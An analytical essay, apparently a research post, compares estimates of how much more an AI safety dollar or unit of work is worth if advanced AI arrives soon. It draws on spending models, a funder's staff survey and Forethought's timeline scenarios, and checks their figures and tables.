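| Industry revenue, relative to the market | 19.9% | 3.5 |

Comparing the faster half of possible decades with the slower half, instead of comparing two points on the distribution, lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 2.0. A ratio of 10 between the fast and slow decades would require volatility of about 36% a year. Dickens found one higher figure, 51%, by estimating performance from the number of parameters in large models. That volatility would give a ratio of 25, but he left it out of the main essay. Benchmark scores from the same period showed volatility of only about 16%, and he attributed the difference to a small sample and uneven model quality.

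All the data predate the release of ChatGPT, and Dickens acknowledges that two of his three methods are purely backward-looking. He also mentions an objection from the writer Gwern that measurable benchmarks are almost no help in judging how near AGI is. If Gwern is right, the volatilities, and therefore the 2.4, might be too low or too high.

A ratio of 2.4 is consistent with Dickens's essay advising against hedging, because he compares AI shares with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, and he expects that portfolio to earn considerably more at the same risk. Compared with the global market portfolio, hedging does better at 15% volatility only if the shares' correlation with AI progress is at least 0.3, and at 10% volatility only if it is at least 0.5. He thinks some hedging is probably worthwhile for donors who can't borrow. His advice therefore depends on what else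 a donor can buy, and the essay's title is not evidence that R is near 1.

He gives a 75% chance that the linear function overstates the value of hedging, and a 20% chance that he has missed some critically important consideration. He says he "basically made up these utility functions without any strong justification", and thinks a different function could change the advice significantly.

### Compounding until AI arrives

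The third function, which Dickens calls "compound-until-AGI", may in his view be more accurate than the linear one. Every dollar spent has some chance of solving the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and the chance shrinks with each further dollar. Wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives. Written as a formula, in a reconstruction whose notation may differ from his, this becomes

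U(W, b) = 1 − (W × e^(r/b))^(1 − c),

where W is wealth today, r is the investment return, b is one divided by the years until transformative AI, and c is the same curvature as before, which must be above 1. The bracket is simply what today's wealth will have grown to by then.

The value of one more dollar held today is the derivative with respect to W. Comparing two worlds whose arrival dates are n years apart, everything cancels except

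R = e^((c − 1) × r × n).

With c at 1.5 and a return of 5%, R is 1.2 for an eight-year gap and 1.6 for an eighteen-year gap. As c approaches 1, the logarithmic case, R approaches 1 for any gap. A dollar has longer to grow in the slow world, but so does the rest of the money, which makes each dollar less useful. With logarithmic returns, these two effects cancel exactly.

Dickens found no reasonable inputs under which this function favoured moving the next dollar into a hedge, only a few absurd ones, such as a hedge with 300% volatility. He doesn't explain the result, but the small ratios probably account for much of it. Even so, R isn't below 1 here, and he reports that hedging falls only slightly short under the most favourable inputs. When he solved for the best overall portfolio, with borrowing allowed, he got 124% of wealth in the diversified asset and 18% in the hedge.

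In the forecasts he used, one standard deviation either side of the Metaculus median of 22 years runs from about 8 to 59 years. Over that range, the linear function gives a ratio of about 7, and the compounding function gives 3.6 with c at 1.5 and a 5% return.

The ratios in the crowding table apply to dollars at the time they are spent. For a dollar held and invested at 5%, the eight-year ratio drops from 6 to 4 if the field grows by 25% a year, and from 2.1 to 1.5 if it grows by 10%. If the field grows as fast as donors' investments, R for a held dollar is 1.

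### Spending schedules

Other models calculate how fast a funder should spend. Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Accumulated research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A program searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the user's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

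The best schedules for 2022–2030, with their own guesses as inputs, use up approximately these shares of the money each year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Actual spending was estimated at no more than 3% a year. On the best schedule, the last dollar does equal good whether it is spent or saved, just as the last dollar in the fair-odds plan does equal good in either use. If actual spending was far below that schedule, then in all nine cases a dollar spent in 2022 did more good than a dollar saved. The gap was widest for short timelines. With medium difficulty, the best schedule beat spending a constant 4% a year by 39% when the median timeline was 2030 and by 12% when it was 2050.

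Holding a dollar forgoes more value in the fast world, so R is higher for a dollar spent now than for one held back. The model doesn't give either value of R directly, because each column represents a whole probability distribution over arrival dates, and the results for different amounts of starting money cover only one set of timelines.

They do describe when it makes sense to bet on long timelines despite expecting short ones, that is, when R for a held dollar is below 1. Success must be unlikely now but much likelier after a few decades of preparation, and other catastrophes must be unlikely in the meantime. Influence must also either stay affordable or not matter much. These are roughly the conditions under which the success curve gave 0.7. They regard this case as rare.

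The ratio depends heavily on the price of influence. Cook and Corlouer guess that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI development as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much. Considering only this input, a dollar spent on influence at 2022 prices is worth 30 times as much as one spent after the price has finished rising. Like Vollmer's 10, this factor is an assumption, and it could be anywhere from 6 to 600 given Cook and Corlouer's range of 0.1% to 10% for the final level.

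Cook's follow-up estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a spending schedule based on the wrong timelines. A funder who goes from near certainty in medium timelines (median 2039) to near certainty in short ones (median 2027) gains 40% in utility by switching schedules. Switching in the other direction gains 20%. In discussing the graphs, however, Cook describes the opposite pattern, with larger gains for people who were wrongly confident of short timelines, so it is unclear whether mistakes do more harm when timelines are short. He also finds that changing one's credence by less than 10 percentage points makes almost no difference to the result.

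Commenters on the original post sharply criticized its numbers. One of them, Phil, who had modelled the timing of donations as a game between several funders, thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone allocating the whole budget, but warned of "mistakes large enough to render the quantitative conclusions unreliable". His main example concerned the "fire alarm", an optional period shortly before AGI in which the funder knows AGI is coming and spends heavily. Cook and Corlouer report that a six-month alarm in which funders spend a tenth of their money raises utility by 36%, and a one-year alarm in which they spend a fifth raises it by 56%.

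Phil noticed that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the unit of money. The model raises yearly spending to a power, 0.3 for ordinary research and 0.05 for research after the alarm. Spending of 500 million dollars, counted in millions, gives 500^0.3 = 6.5 before the alarm and 500^0.05 = 1.4 after it. Counted in billions, the same money gives 0.81 before and 0.97 after, so it now produces more after the alarm. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the problem shouldn't arise when the unit is millions. He proposed using one exponent throughout, with a multiplier for the alarm period. The gains of 36% and 56% are the obvious figures for estimating what held money is worth in a fast world, but they come from the part of the model with the error.

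Dickens had earlier built a toy model for the same purpose and got much lower spending rates. In his model, the funder decides once a decade how much to spend, and both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe are uncertain. If the median arrival date is around 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is a decade away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years.

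Much of the gap between 5% and 35% probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In Dickens's model, the funder values capital that remains after a safe AGI, which gives it an extra reason to save. An earlier draft of his left this out, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. In August 2026 a commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose view is close to theirs. He argues that once AI is rapidly improving itself, either people have already lost, or they are winning and funding is abundant, so money saved for that point will do vastly less good.

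Dickens's toy model also assumes that a funder can turn any sum into research instantly, which overstates the value of money held until late. Under Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, a funder who saves three years' research budget and spends it all in the last year before AGI gets 3^0.3, or about 1.4, years' worth of research, compared with 3 years' worth from steady spending.

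## The threefold figure taken from a funder's internal survey

Trevor Levin, who works mostly on US AI policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote *Timelines to what?*, the June 2026 post that advises against the master's degree. Compared with a world where advanced AI arrives in 2029–2036, he treats a person's work as 3 times as valuable if AI arrives before 2029 and a third as valuable if AI arrives after 2036. The work is therefore 9 times as valuable in the earliest worlds as in the latest.

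He says the numbers come from "crudely repurposing the median answers to a slightly different question" in a survey that Coefficient Giving ran internally in 2024. He thinks the numbers are quite possibly totally wrong, though the arguments for higher ratios seem to him about as good as those for lower ones.

No other public record of the survey appears to exist. The wording of the question, the number of respondents and the range of their answers are unknown. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put the funder's whole staff at about 110 in March 2024. Many of them worked on causes other than AI, so a staff survey about AI probably had well under a hundred respondents.

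The post appeared in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, but Levin offers the figures as his own rough numbers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as tlevin, he posts in a personal capacity unless he states otherwise. Citing the threefold figure as the funder's position would be a mistake.

### From 15% to 44%

Levin applies the multipliers to what he calls decision importance, the share of people's decisions about AI's future that falls in a given period. He prefers this to the date when AI reaches some level, because important decisions come both before and after that date. His forecast of AI progress roughly follows Ryan Greenblatt's, which he takes to mean a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Decision importance is spread later than automation. Levin reports that in a recent conversation Greenblatt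 endorsed something like 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

Multiplying these by 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which total 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives Levin's weights of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. If importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it falls after the end of 2034 without the adjustment and after early 2030 with it.

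The table repeats the calculation with other multipliers. As in Levin's version, each row applies the multiplier to worlds where advanced AI arrives before 2029 and its reciprocal to worlds where advanced AI arrives after 2036.

| Multiplier | Gap between earliest and latest worlds | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 2.25-fold | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
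| 3 (Levin) | 9-fold | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 100-fold | 75% | 13% | 10% | 2% |

A multiplier of 1.5 spreads the weight nearly evenly across the four periods, while a multiplier of 10 leaves almost none for the years after 2036. If the tenfold figure is instead the gap between the earliest and latest worlds, the multiplier is about 3.2 and the weights are 45%, 24%, 19% and 12%, nearly the same as Levin's. Comparing Levin's figure with Vollmer's 10 therefore requires knowing which gap is meant.

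The post uses four periods instead of a fast world and a slow world, but they can be merged into two. If the fast world covers everything before 2029, its multiplier is 3 and the later periods average 0.69, so R is about 4.4. If the fast world runs to the end of 2032, R is about 3, and if it runs to the end of 2036, R is 4.5.

Crowding alone could produce these ratios. The midpoints of 2027–2028 and 2029–2036 are five years apart, and with logarithmic returns, a threefold fall in marginal value over five years requires safety spending to grow by about 25% a year. If 2041 stands for the last period, the next threefold fall takes eight years and requires growth of about 15% a year. Cook and Corlouer guessed that research spending had grown by 25% a year. This agreement is mild evidence that the threefold ratio is plausible, but the ratio and the 25% growth rate are both guesses.

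### How much the example needs the 3

The master's degree takes up 2027 and 2028, and Levin assumes that it makes the graduate 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and has no effect after that. Without any multiplier, the student gives up 15 points of decision importance and gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036, which is 18, so the degree is narrowly worth it. With a multiplier of 3, the student gives up 45 points and still gains 18.

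The two sides balance at a multiplier of 1.2, so Levin's advice would be the same at 1.5 or 10 as it is at 3. The 1/3 doesn't affect the result, because the degree has no effect after 2036.

The threshold changes if the student couldn't have influenced some of the early decisions anyway. Levin thinks people have probably already made some of the important ones. If decisions made before January 2027 account for a third of the importance before 2029, the student gives up only 10 points and breaks even at a multiplier of 1.8.

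A funder's choices can be much more sensitive to the multiplier. Suppose two projects cost the same, and one helps only before 2029 while the other helps only after 2036. With Greenblatt's weights of 15% and 40%, the early project is better if work before 2029 is more than 40/15, or about 2.7, times as valuable as work after 2036. Levin's ninefold gap favors the early project, but a multiplier of 1.5 gives a gap of 2.25, which favors the later one.

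How much to discount worlds where advanced AI comes late also depends on the project. Levin summarises Greenblatt's reasons for favouring short timelines as neglectedness and tractability, and notes in a footnote that they don't apply equally to every long-term investment. A master's degree loses value in those later worlds mainly because more people will be working on the problem by then. Research aimed at those worlds has the same disadvantage, and the researchers must also guess what AI development will look like many years from now. If 1/3 is the right weight for the degree, the research should get a lower one.

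It is also unclear what the multipliers apply to, because Levin states them for worlds but multiplies weights for calendar periods. Suppose AI automates its own research in 2028 and governments make the big decisions in 2030. Timelines are short in that world, but its decisions fall in the 2029–2032 period, so Levin gives them a multiplier of 1, though the arguments for acting on short timelines seem to apply to them. This could matter a good deal, because Greenblatt's 25% chance of automation by September 2028 is well above the 15% of decision importance before 2029. If half of the importance in 2029–2032 belongs to such worlds and gets the multiplier of 3, that period has 39% of the weight and the years before 2029 have 35%.

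### What a median of staff guesses can show

A median of 3 means that at least half of the respondents answered 3 or more. This is some evidence that an AI safety dollar is worth more if advanced AI comes soon, since people who assess AI safety grants for a living have seen many projects succeed and fail. But the median doesn't show how far apart the answers were. Answers of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 have the same median as answers of 0.5, 3 and 50.

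The ninefold gap is weaker still, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the product. Suppose three people answer:

| Respondent | Before 2029 | After 2036 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 3-fold |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3-fold |
| C | 10 | 1/10 | 100-fold |

The median multipliers are 3 and 1/3, the same as Levin's, and together imply a ninefold gap. But two of the three people think the gap is threefold, and none of them thinks it is ninefold.

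Even if the arguments for higher and lower ratios balance, the middle value may not be the right one to use. If the value of later work is fixed, and work before 2029 is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or 6 times as much, the average multiplier is 3.75. A donor maximising expected good should use the average, which depends on the spread of the answers.

All the respondents presumably worked for one funder, and those who work on AI there have mostly chosen to do so because they think the risk is serious. They also read many of the same documents and talk to each other, so fifty answers from them carry less information than fifty independent ones. A commenter made the same complaint about the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), objecting that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, had given them memos by its central figures to read,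 and had then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, but agreed that the effect was real.

The survey's date also matters, because "before 2029" could mean almost five years of work in 2024 but meant two and a half in June 2026. A grant to train researchers that takes three years to produce results might have seemed useful in 2024 for worlds where advanced AI comes before 2029, and be nearly useless for them now. But someone who thinks the remaining time is more critical might now give a higher multiplier. It is unclear whether staff would still answer 3.

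Levin applies the answers to one person's career, but the original question may have been about grants, people or something else. If it was about grants, the 3 may be closer to R than his use of it suggests. If it was about people's work, the ratio for money could be lower, because the memos leaders wrote for the 2026 poll's event broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent, not funding.

The threefold figure would also fall if funders acted on it. With logarithmic returns, doubling all the effort aimed at short timelines would cut it to 1.5. Levin isn't sure the field's present allocation is far from the one his weights imply. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the community's effort goes towards each timeline, which would be a way to check.

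### Other polls

No published poll of grantmakers or safety researchers seems to ask how much more good a unit of money or work does if advanced AI comes soon than if it comes later, though several ask similar questions.

The 2026 survey of leaders covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the respondents' median year for a 50% chance of it was 2033. The organisers also asked whether the community should direct more or less effort, at the current margin, to each of several risks, on a scale from −2 to +2. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14 on average. People whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more effort on it, and people with later dates leaned substantially towards less.

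That split doesn't show that R is high, because it compares different people. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 might want less money spent on misalignment today and still believe that a dollar would do ten times as much good if AGI came in 2028. To estimate R, the organisers would have had to ask each person about both scenarios. One commenter also suspected that some attendees had voted for more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Levin's question could have had a similar problem, but outsiders can't check because its wording is unpublished.

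*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* shows how rough such numbers can be even when the question is more concrete. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of several goods with that of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS. He kept 50 of 61 responses. One of the goods was a million dollars for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values, and the median answer valued one researcher at $125,000 of that money. The answers varied widely, and he recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

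A commenter familiar with MATS wrote that $100,000, the rounded figure, was 4 to 5 times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. Another replied that the last person admitted is worse than the typical graduate, and that somebody also has to pay for the training candidates get before they apply. So the gap may not be a mistake. Still, the median and the simplest cost figure differed by more than Levin's threefold step, even though people could look up part of the answer. Nobody can look up the answer to Levin's question, which requires imagining two futures. The blogger didn't report any question about timelines.

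A closer match might have come from a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on a statement by moving a slider. In *Propose a debate topic* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Broad Timelines*, proposed the statement "EAs aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines". A reply suggested that the debate avoid judging the community and ask, for example, about the next $100,000 invested in AI safety. That would have been almost the question a donor needs answered, if voters also had to say how their answer depended on when advanced AI arrives. In March 2026, Tremlett's *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* announced a different subject, whether a world where AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings.

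A reader of Delaney's post suggested that a more useful survey could be a table with specific interventions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The reader thought that even "high", "medium" and "low" might be worthwhile, since some interventions could turn out to be useful whenever AI arrives. Filling in the table separately for money and for people's time would also avoid applying a multiplier from a funder's survey to a student's career.

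## The scenario estimate that favours a 2035 timeline for funders

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the January 2026 Forethought note on timelines and leverage, have published something close to that table, but it covers two broad aims instead of specific interventions. For preventing an AI takeover, they advise that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on short timelines, and funders on timelines closer to 2035.

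The three scenarios have AI research and development fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely achieves this first, and capabilities then rise quickly, mostly through better software. Safety donors are rich because they hold stakes in AI companies, but they haven't managed to spend most of the money. In the 2035 scenario, the United States is still more likely to lead, though China has a substantial chance. By 2045 the two countries are about even.

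The authors also expect takeoff, the period between automated research and AI far beyond human ability, to be slower if AI arrives later. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and producing more of them. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. If each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, takeoff starts later and takes longer.

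### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to affect the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup.

Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where a future after a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is P × K. If someone's work raises P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the gain is

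(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover, P, rises from 70% to 72%, and the value of the future if a takeover is avoided, K, rises from 0.20 to 0.22, where 1 is the best possible future. Takeover impact is then 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and trajectory impact is 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.0144. Both quantities rose by two points, but the rise in K is worth more because avoiding a takeover doesn't gain much if the future that follows is only a fifth as good as it could be.

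For money spent on preventing a takeover, this gives

R = (K in the fast world ÷ K in the slow world) × (risk reduction per dollar in the fast world ÷ risk reduction per dollar in the slow world).

Crowding and the success curve belong to the second factor. The note's appendix puts numbers only on the first.

### The appendix

The authors assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best future, and they estimate that chance by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on success in the rows above it.

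| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
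| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated from the rows above | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Good-enough values are ones that would lead to the right values after careful reflection. The last row covers ways that could still go wrong, such as people fixing their values too early or groups with different values failing to strike bargains that suit them all. A fifth term, the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone well, is set to 1 for every date. This doesn't affect the ratios if the true figure is the same at each date.

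To get her first row, Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate every other country) in the three scenarios, and the United States 85%, 55% and 35%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China has that advantage, and the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7% if the United States has it. For 2027 the total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it.

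Her 2045 product contains an error. The four factors she shows multiply to about 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. Lowering either of the last two factors by five points would produce 0.14, so perhaps she revised one of them without updating the product. The future after an avoided takeover is worth 1.93 times as much in 2035 as in 2045 with the published figure, and 1.75 times as much with the recalculated one. MacAskill's ratio for the same two dates is about 1.6 either way. The error doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035, and 2035 still comes out ahead.

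### Reading the 1.29 and the 1.54

Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. So, leaving probability aside, concentrating on 2027 makes sense only for someone who could cut takeover risk by at least 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) in that scenario than in the 2035 one. In the authors' example, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by more than about one and a half points in the 2027 scenario.

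Neither number gives the relative value of a dollar in the two worlds, because that also depends on how much a dollar reduces the risk in each. If the reduction were equal, R for 2027 against 2035 would be the inverse of each number, about 0.78 on Taylor's figures and 0.65 on MacAskill's. Otherwise, R would be that inverse multiplied by the ratio of the 2027 reduction to the 2035 reduction.

| Risk reduction per dollar, 2027 relative to 2035 | R with Taylor's figures | R with MacAskill's figures |
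|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

Accounting for the value of the future can therefore reverse only a small advantage for fast worlds. A donor who accepted Vollmer's assumed tenfold figure would still get a ratio well above 1.

Even the modest discount depends on the least certain rows. Between 2027 and 2035, the first two rows together raise K by only 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. The other 25% and 47% come from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. The note names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of short timelines, but that row of the table changes rather little. Some of the same worry also enters the values row, where Taylor considers cases in which about 100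 people end up with power, and MacAskill points out that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that some of them have good enough values.

A donor who thinks all futures without an AI takeover are about equally good can set the first factor to 1.

The authors don't put much weight on the numbers. They initially thought the future would probably be more valuable on longer timelines, because the short ones seemed so chaotic. After the exercise they found this "really non-obvious" and thought that a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could have ranked the short timeline first. They want readers to see that the calculation should include the value of the future.

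Their leverage also differs from R in how it responds to more money. They count growing resources as a reason to expect larger risk reductions on longer timelines, and cite past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community. This is right for the community as a whole, which can do more with more money. But as other people's money grows, crowding reduces the value of one more dollar. The note mentions this under the heading of fewer great opportunities, but never compares the sizes of the two effects.

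With 10% growth over eight years, crowding alone gave an R of 2.1. Multiplying by 0.78 or 0.65 leaves roughly 1.6 or 1.4. For 2035 to be the better target for a funder, something else has to reduce a dollar's effect in the fast world by at least 30–40%. The proposed reason is the difficulty of spending money quickly.

### The assumed loss of the American lead

One reader welcomed the note as a correction to a community that seemed to neglect medium and long timelines. Another thought the note barely explained a major premise, that authoritarian countries would control more of the future if AI came later. This reader asked why the United States should be expected to lose its lead, and whether the reason was just reversion to the mean.

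The note's reasons are that China may overtake Western companies or learn to make advanced chips itself, and that a later takeoff would depend more on mass-producing chips, where Chinese industry may have an edge. The AI Futures Project is fairly confident of an American lead in 2027–2028, but in *Why America Wins* it agrees that China will be in a strong position if takeoff doesn't happen until the 2030s. It thinks China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if the US keeps enforcing sanctions half-heartedly, or in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict and covers key equipment.

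The present gap is small enough for this to be plausible. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and one in which China competes near the frontier, with chip policy deciding much of the difference. Anthropic has an interest in the policies it recommends because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, but the AI Futures Project also describes the lead as depending on choices governments haven't made yet. Taylor's 10%, 30% and 50% are therefore guesses about those choices as much as about China.

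But if the objection is correct, it makes short timelines look worse. If China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at 10% in every year and the United States gains the difference, Taylor's first row rises to about 88% for 2035 and 90% for 2045, while 2027 doesn't change. Her 2035 product becomes 0.30, and R for 2027 against 2035 at equal risk reduction falls from 0.78 to 0.70. The 2045 product reaches only 0.19 if her other figures stay the same. But some of her pessimism about values in 2045 is also about China. If the last two rows kept their 2035 values, the 2045 product would be about the same as the 2035 one.

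### How fast a funder can spend

Taylor and MacAskill give a qualitative argument for treating funders separately from people who work directly on the problem. They doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in the short scenario, because there would be so little time to start projects and train researchers. They expect talent to be the limit, which would make experienced people valuable and money less so. On longer timelines a funder can build up gradually, and a slower takeoff may leave a long period in which to pay for work by AI systems.

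An invented example shows how much a spending limit can matter. Suppose the field can use 1 billion dollars well this year and 50% more each year after that. It can then use 2.5 billion over two years, 21 billion over six and 113 billion over ten. If AI took over research after two years, a funder with 20 billion would still have most of it, and the last dollar in the account would have an R of zero because it had done nothing.

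That result applies to the last dollar of a very large fortune. A donor with 50,000 dollars can give it to an existing organisation, so the question is whether such organisations are short of money. According to *Forethought has room for more funding*, the research group that published the note has a funding gap even though Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, have endorsed it and are recommending it to others. The appeal explains that the work is unusual and that the private donors who like it don't give enough. A fundraising appeal isn't neutral evidence, but this one suggests that endorsement by big funders doesn't guarantee that a gap gets filled. *We need unhobbled donors* argues more broadly that new money will reach the field slowly and unevenly, so donors who can move quickly should give early to neglected projects that the largest funders won't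 support.

Existing teams can also buy more computing power without hiring anyone. If 1,000 safety researchers could each make good use of an extra million dollars a year for experiments and AI assistance, they would use a billion dollars a year. That is much more than a small donor has but much less than tens of billions, and each researcher can check only so many results in a day. Computing power therefore weakens the authors' point for most donors, but not for the very largest.

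*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* suggests faster ways to spend money. Its author, Carol N, writing for the funding platform Manifund, notes that campaigns will spend 20 billion dollars on the 2026 American election and probably much more on the one in 2028. The post also suggests giving 100 million dollars to Manifund's regrantors, or buying a college. These examples show that funders can spend money quickly, but the post doesn't estimate how much an extra campaign dollar would reduce the risk of a takeover. The 2028 election also falls after the end of Forethought's short scenario, so spending on it couldn't help in that scenario.

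Many other uses of money have the same problem. The note lists several that take years to produce results: outreach to school and university students, support for candidates for state or junior national office, and building a strong AI safety field in China. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now are worth most if AI comes soon. R could be close to zero for a funder who backs student groups and well above 1 for one who pays for those plans. The time left in the short scenario has also shrunk since it was described. A grant made in January 2026 had almost two years to work before the end of 2027, and one made in October has less than fifteen months.

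The third part of the argument, paying AI systems to do the work, is in some tension with what MacAskill argued later in 2026. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors shouldn't treat advanced AI as a deadline for spending. They say that once AI can substitute for human workers, hiring will no longer limit how fast organisations can grow. They therefore think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, when investments may also have grown tenfold to a hundredfold.

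If that holds in fast worlds as well, money left over at the end of 2027 isn't wasted, and the note loses much of its reason for favouring a 2035 timeline for funders. The remaining reason is that donors may have less time to buy AI labour in a fast world. Suppose they can usefully buy 10 billion dollars' worth a year, for six months in the fast world and three years in the slow one. A funder with 20 billion could spend only a quarter of it in the fast world but all of it in the slow one, while a funder with 4 billion could spend everything in both. These figures are invented too, and nobody knows how long the real period would last or whether people would still be directing the AI systems by the end of it.

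MacAskill worries that giving on a large scale may require learning from real projects, one step after another, and that no amount of AI labour could speed this up. This would count against saving, and it would also favour slow worlds, where donors have more years to learn. Carol N similarly argues that donors who give now learn what works and help organisations build trust, both of which take calendar time. She also objects that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

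In a draft that Forethought shared with a few people, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of the present budget before the end of 2029. Carol N's side of the disagreement would make it 30–50%. Both shares compare spending before and after one date instead of comparing two worlds, so neither is an estimate of R.

Her main reason is that other donors will soon crowd the field. Suppose a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic spending. A billion dollars given this year might be half of the total. If the donor instead keeps the money invested in AI until it grows tenfold, they will have 10 billion. But other donors are about to bring 100 billion a year, which is also invested in AI and will have grown tenfold too, so the donor's 10 billion will be 1% of a trillion.

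The 100 billion looks high as a yearly figure. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, expects hundreds of billions in total, including the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about 220 billion when she wrote. If the total were 500 billion and donors gave away 5% a year, the waiting donor's share would be about 4% instead of 1%, still a large drop from a half. This drop applies to money held until after the growth, so it lowers the value of a saved dollar in any world where AI shares rise sharply, presumably including the one where advanced AI comes soon.

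Taylor and MacAskill's estimate seems to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that values safety work separately for specific arrival years. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic have published scenarios, but those are about which country leads.

### Why work on better futures favours long timelines

For people trying to improve the future after an avoided takeover, the paper tentatively recommends focusing on long timelines such as 2045. This is mainly because the formula multiplies trajectory impact by P, the probability of avoiding a takeover, since better institutions or wiser leaders matter only if people avoid one. P is probably higher when AI comes later, because the field will have had longer to grow, society will know more, and a slower takeoff gives people more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to watch over stronger ones. However, current AI, trained first on human writing, may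 be unusually easy to align, and an early takeoff is the most likely to come from this kind of AI.

The note gives no figures for P. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were, for illustration, 50% in the fast world and 85% in the slow one, a dollar that improves the future equally in both would have an R of 0.50 / 0.85, or about 0.6. Because P can't exceed 100%, this effect can't push R below the fast world's chance of avoiding a takeover.

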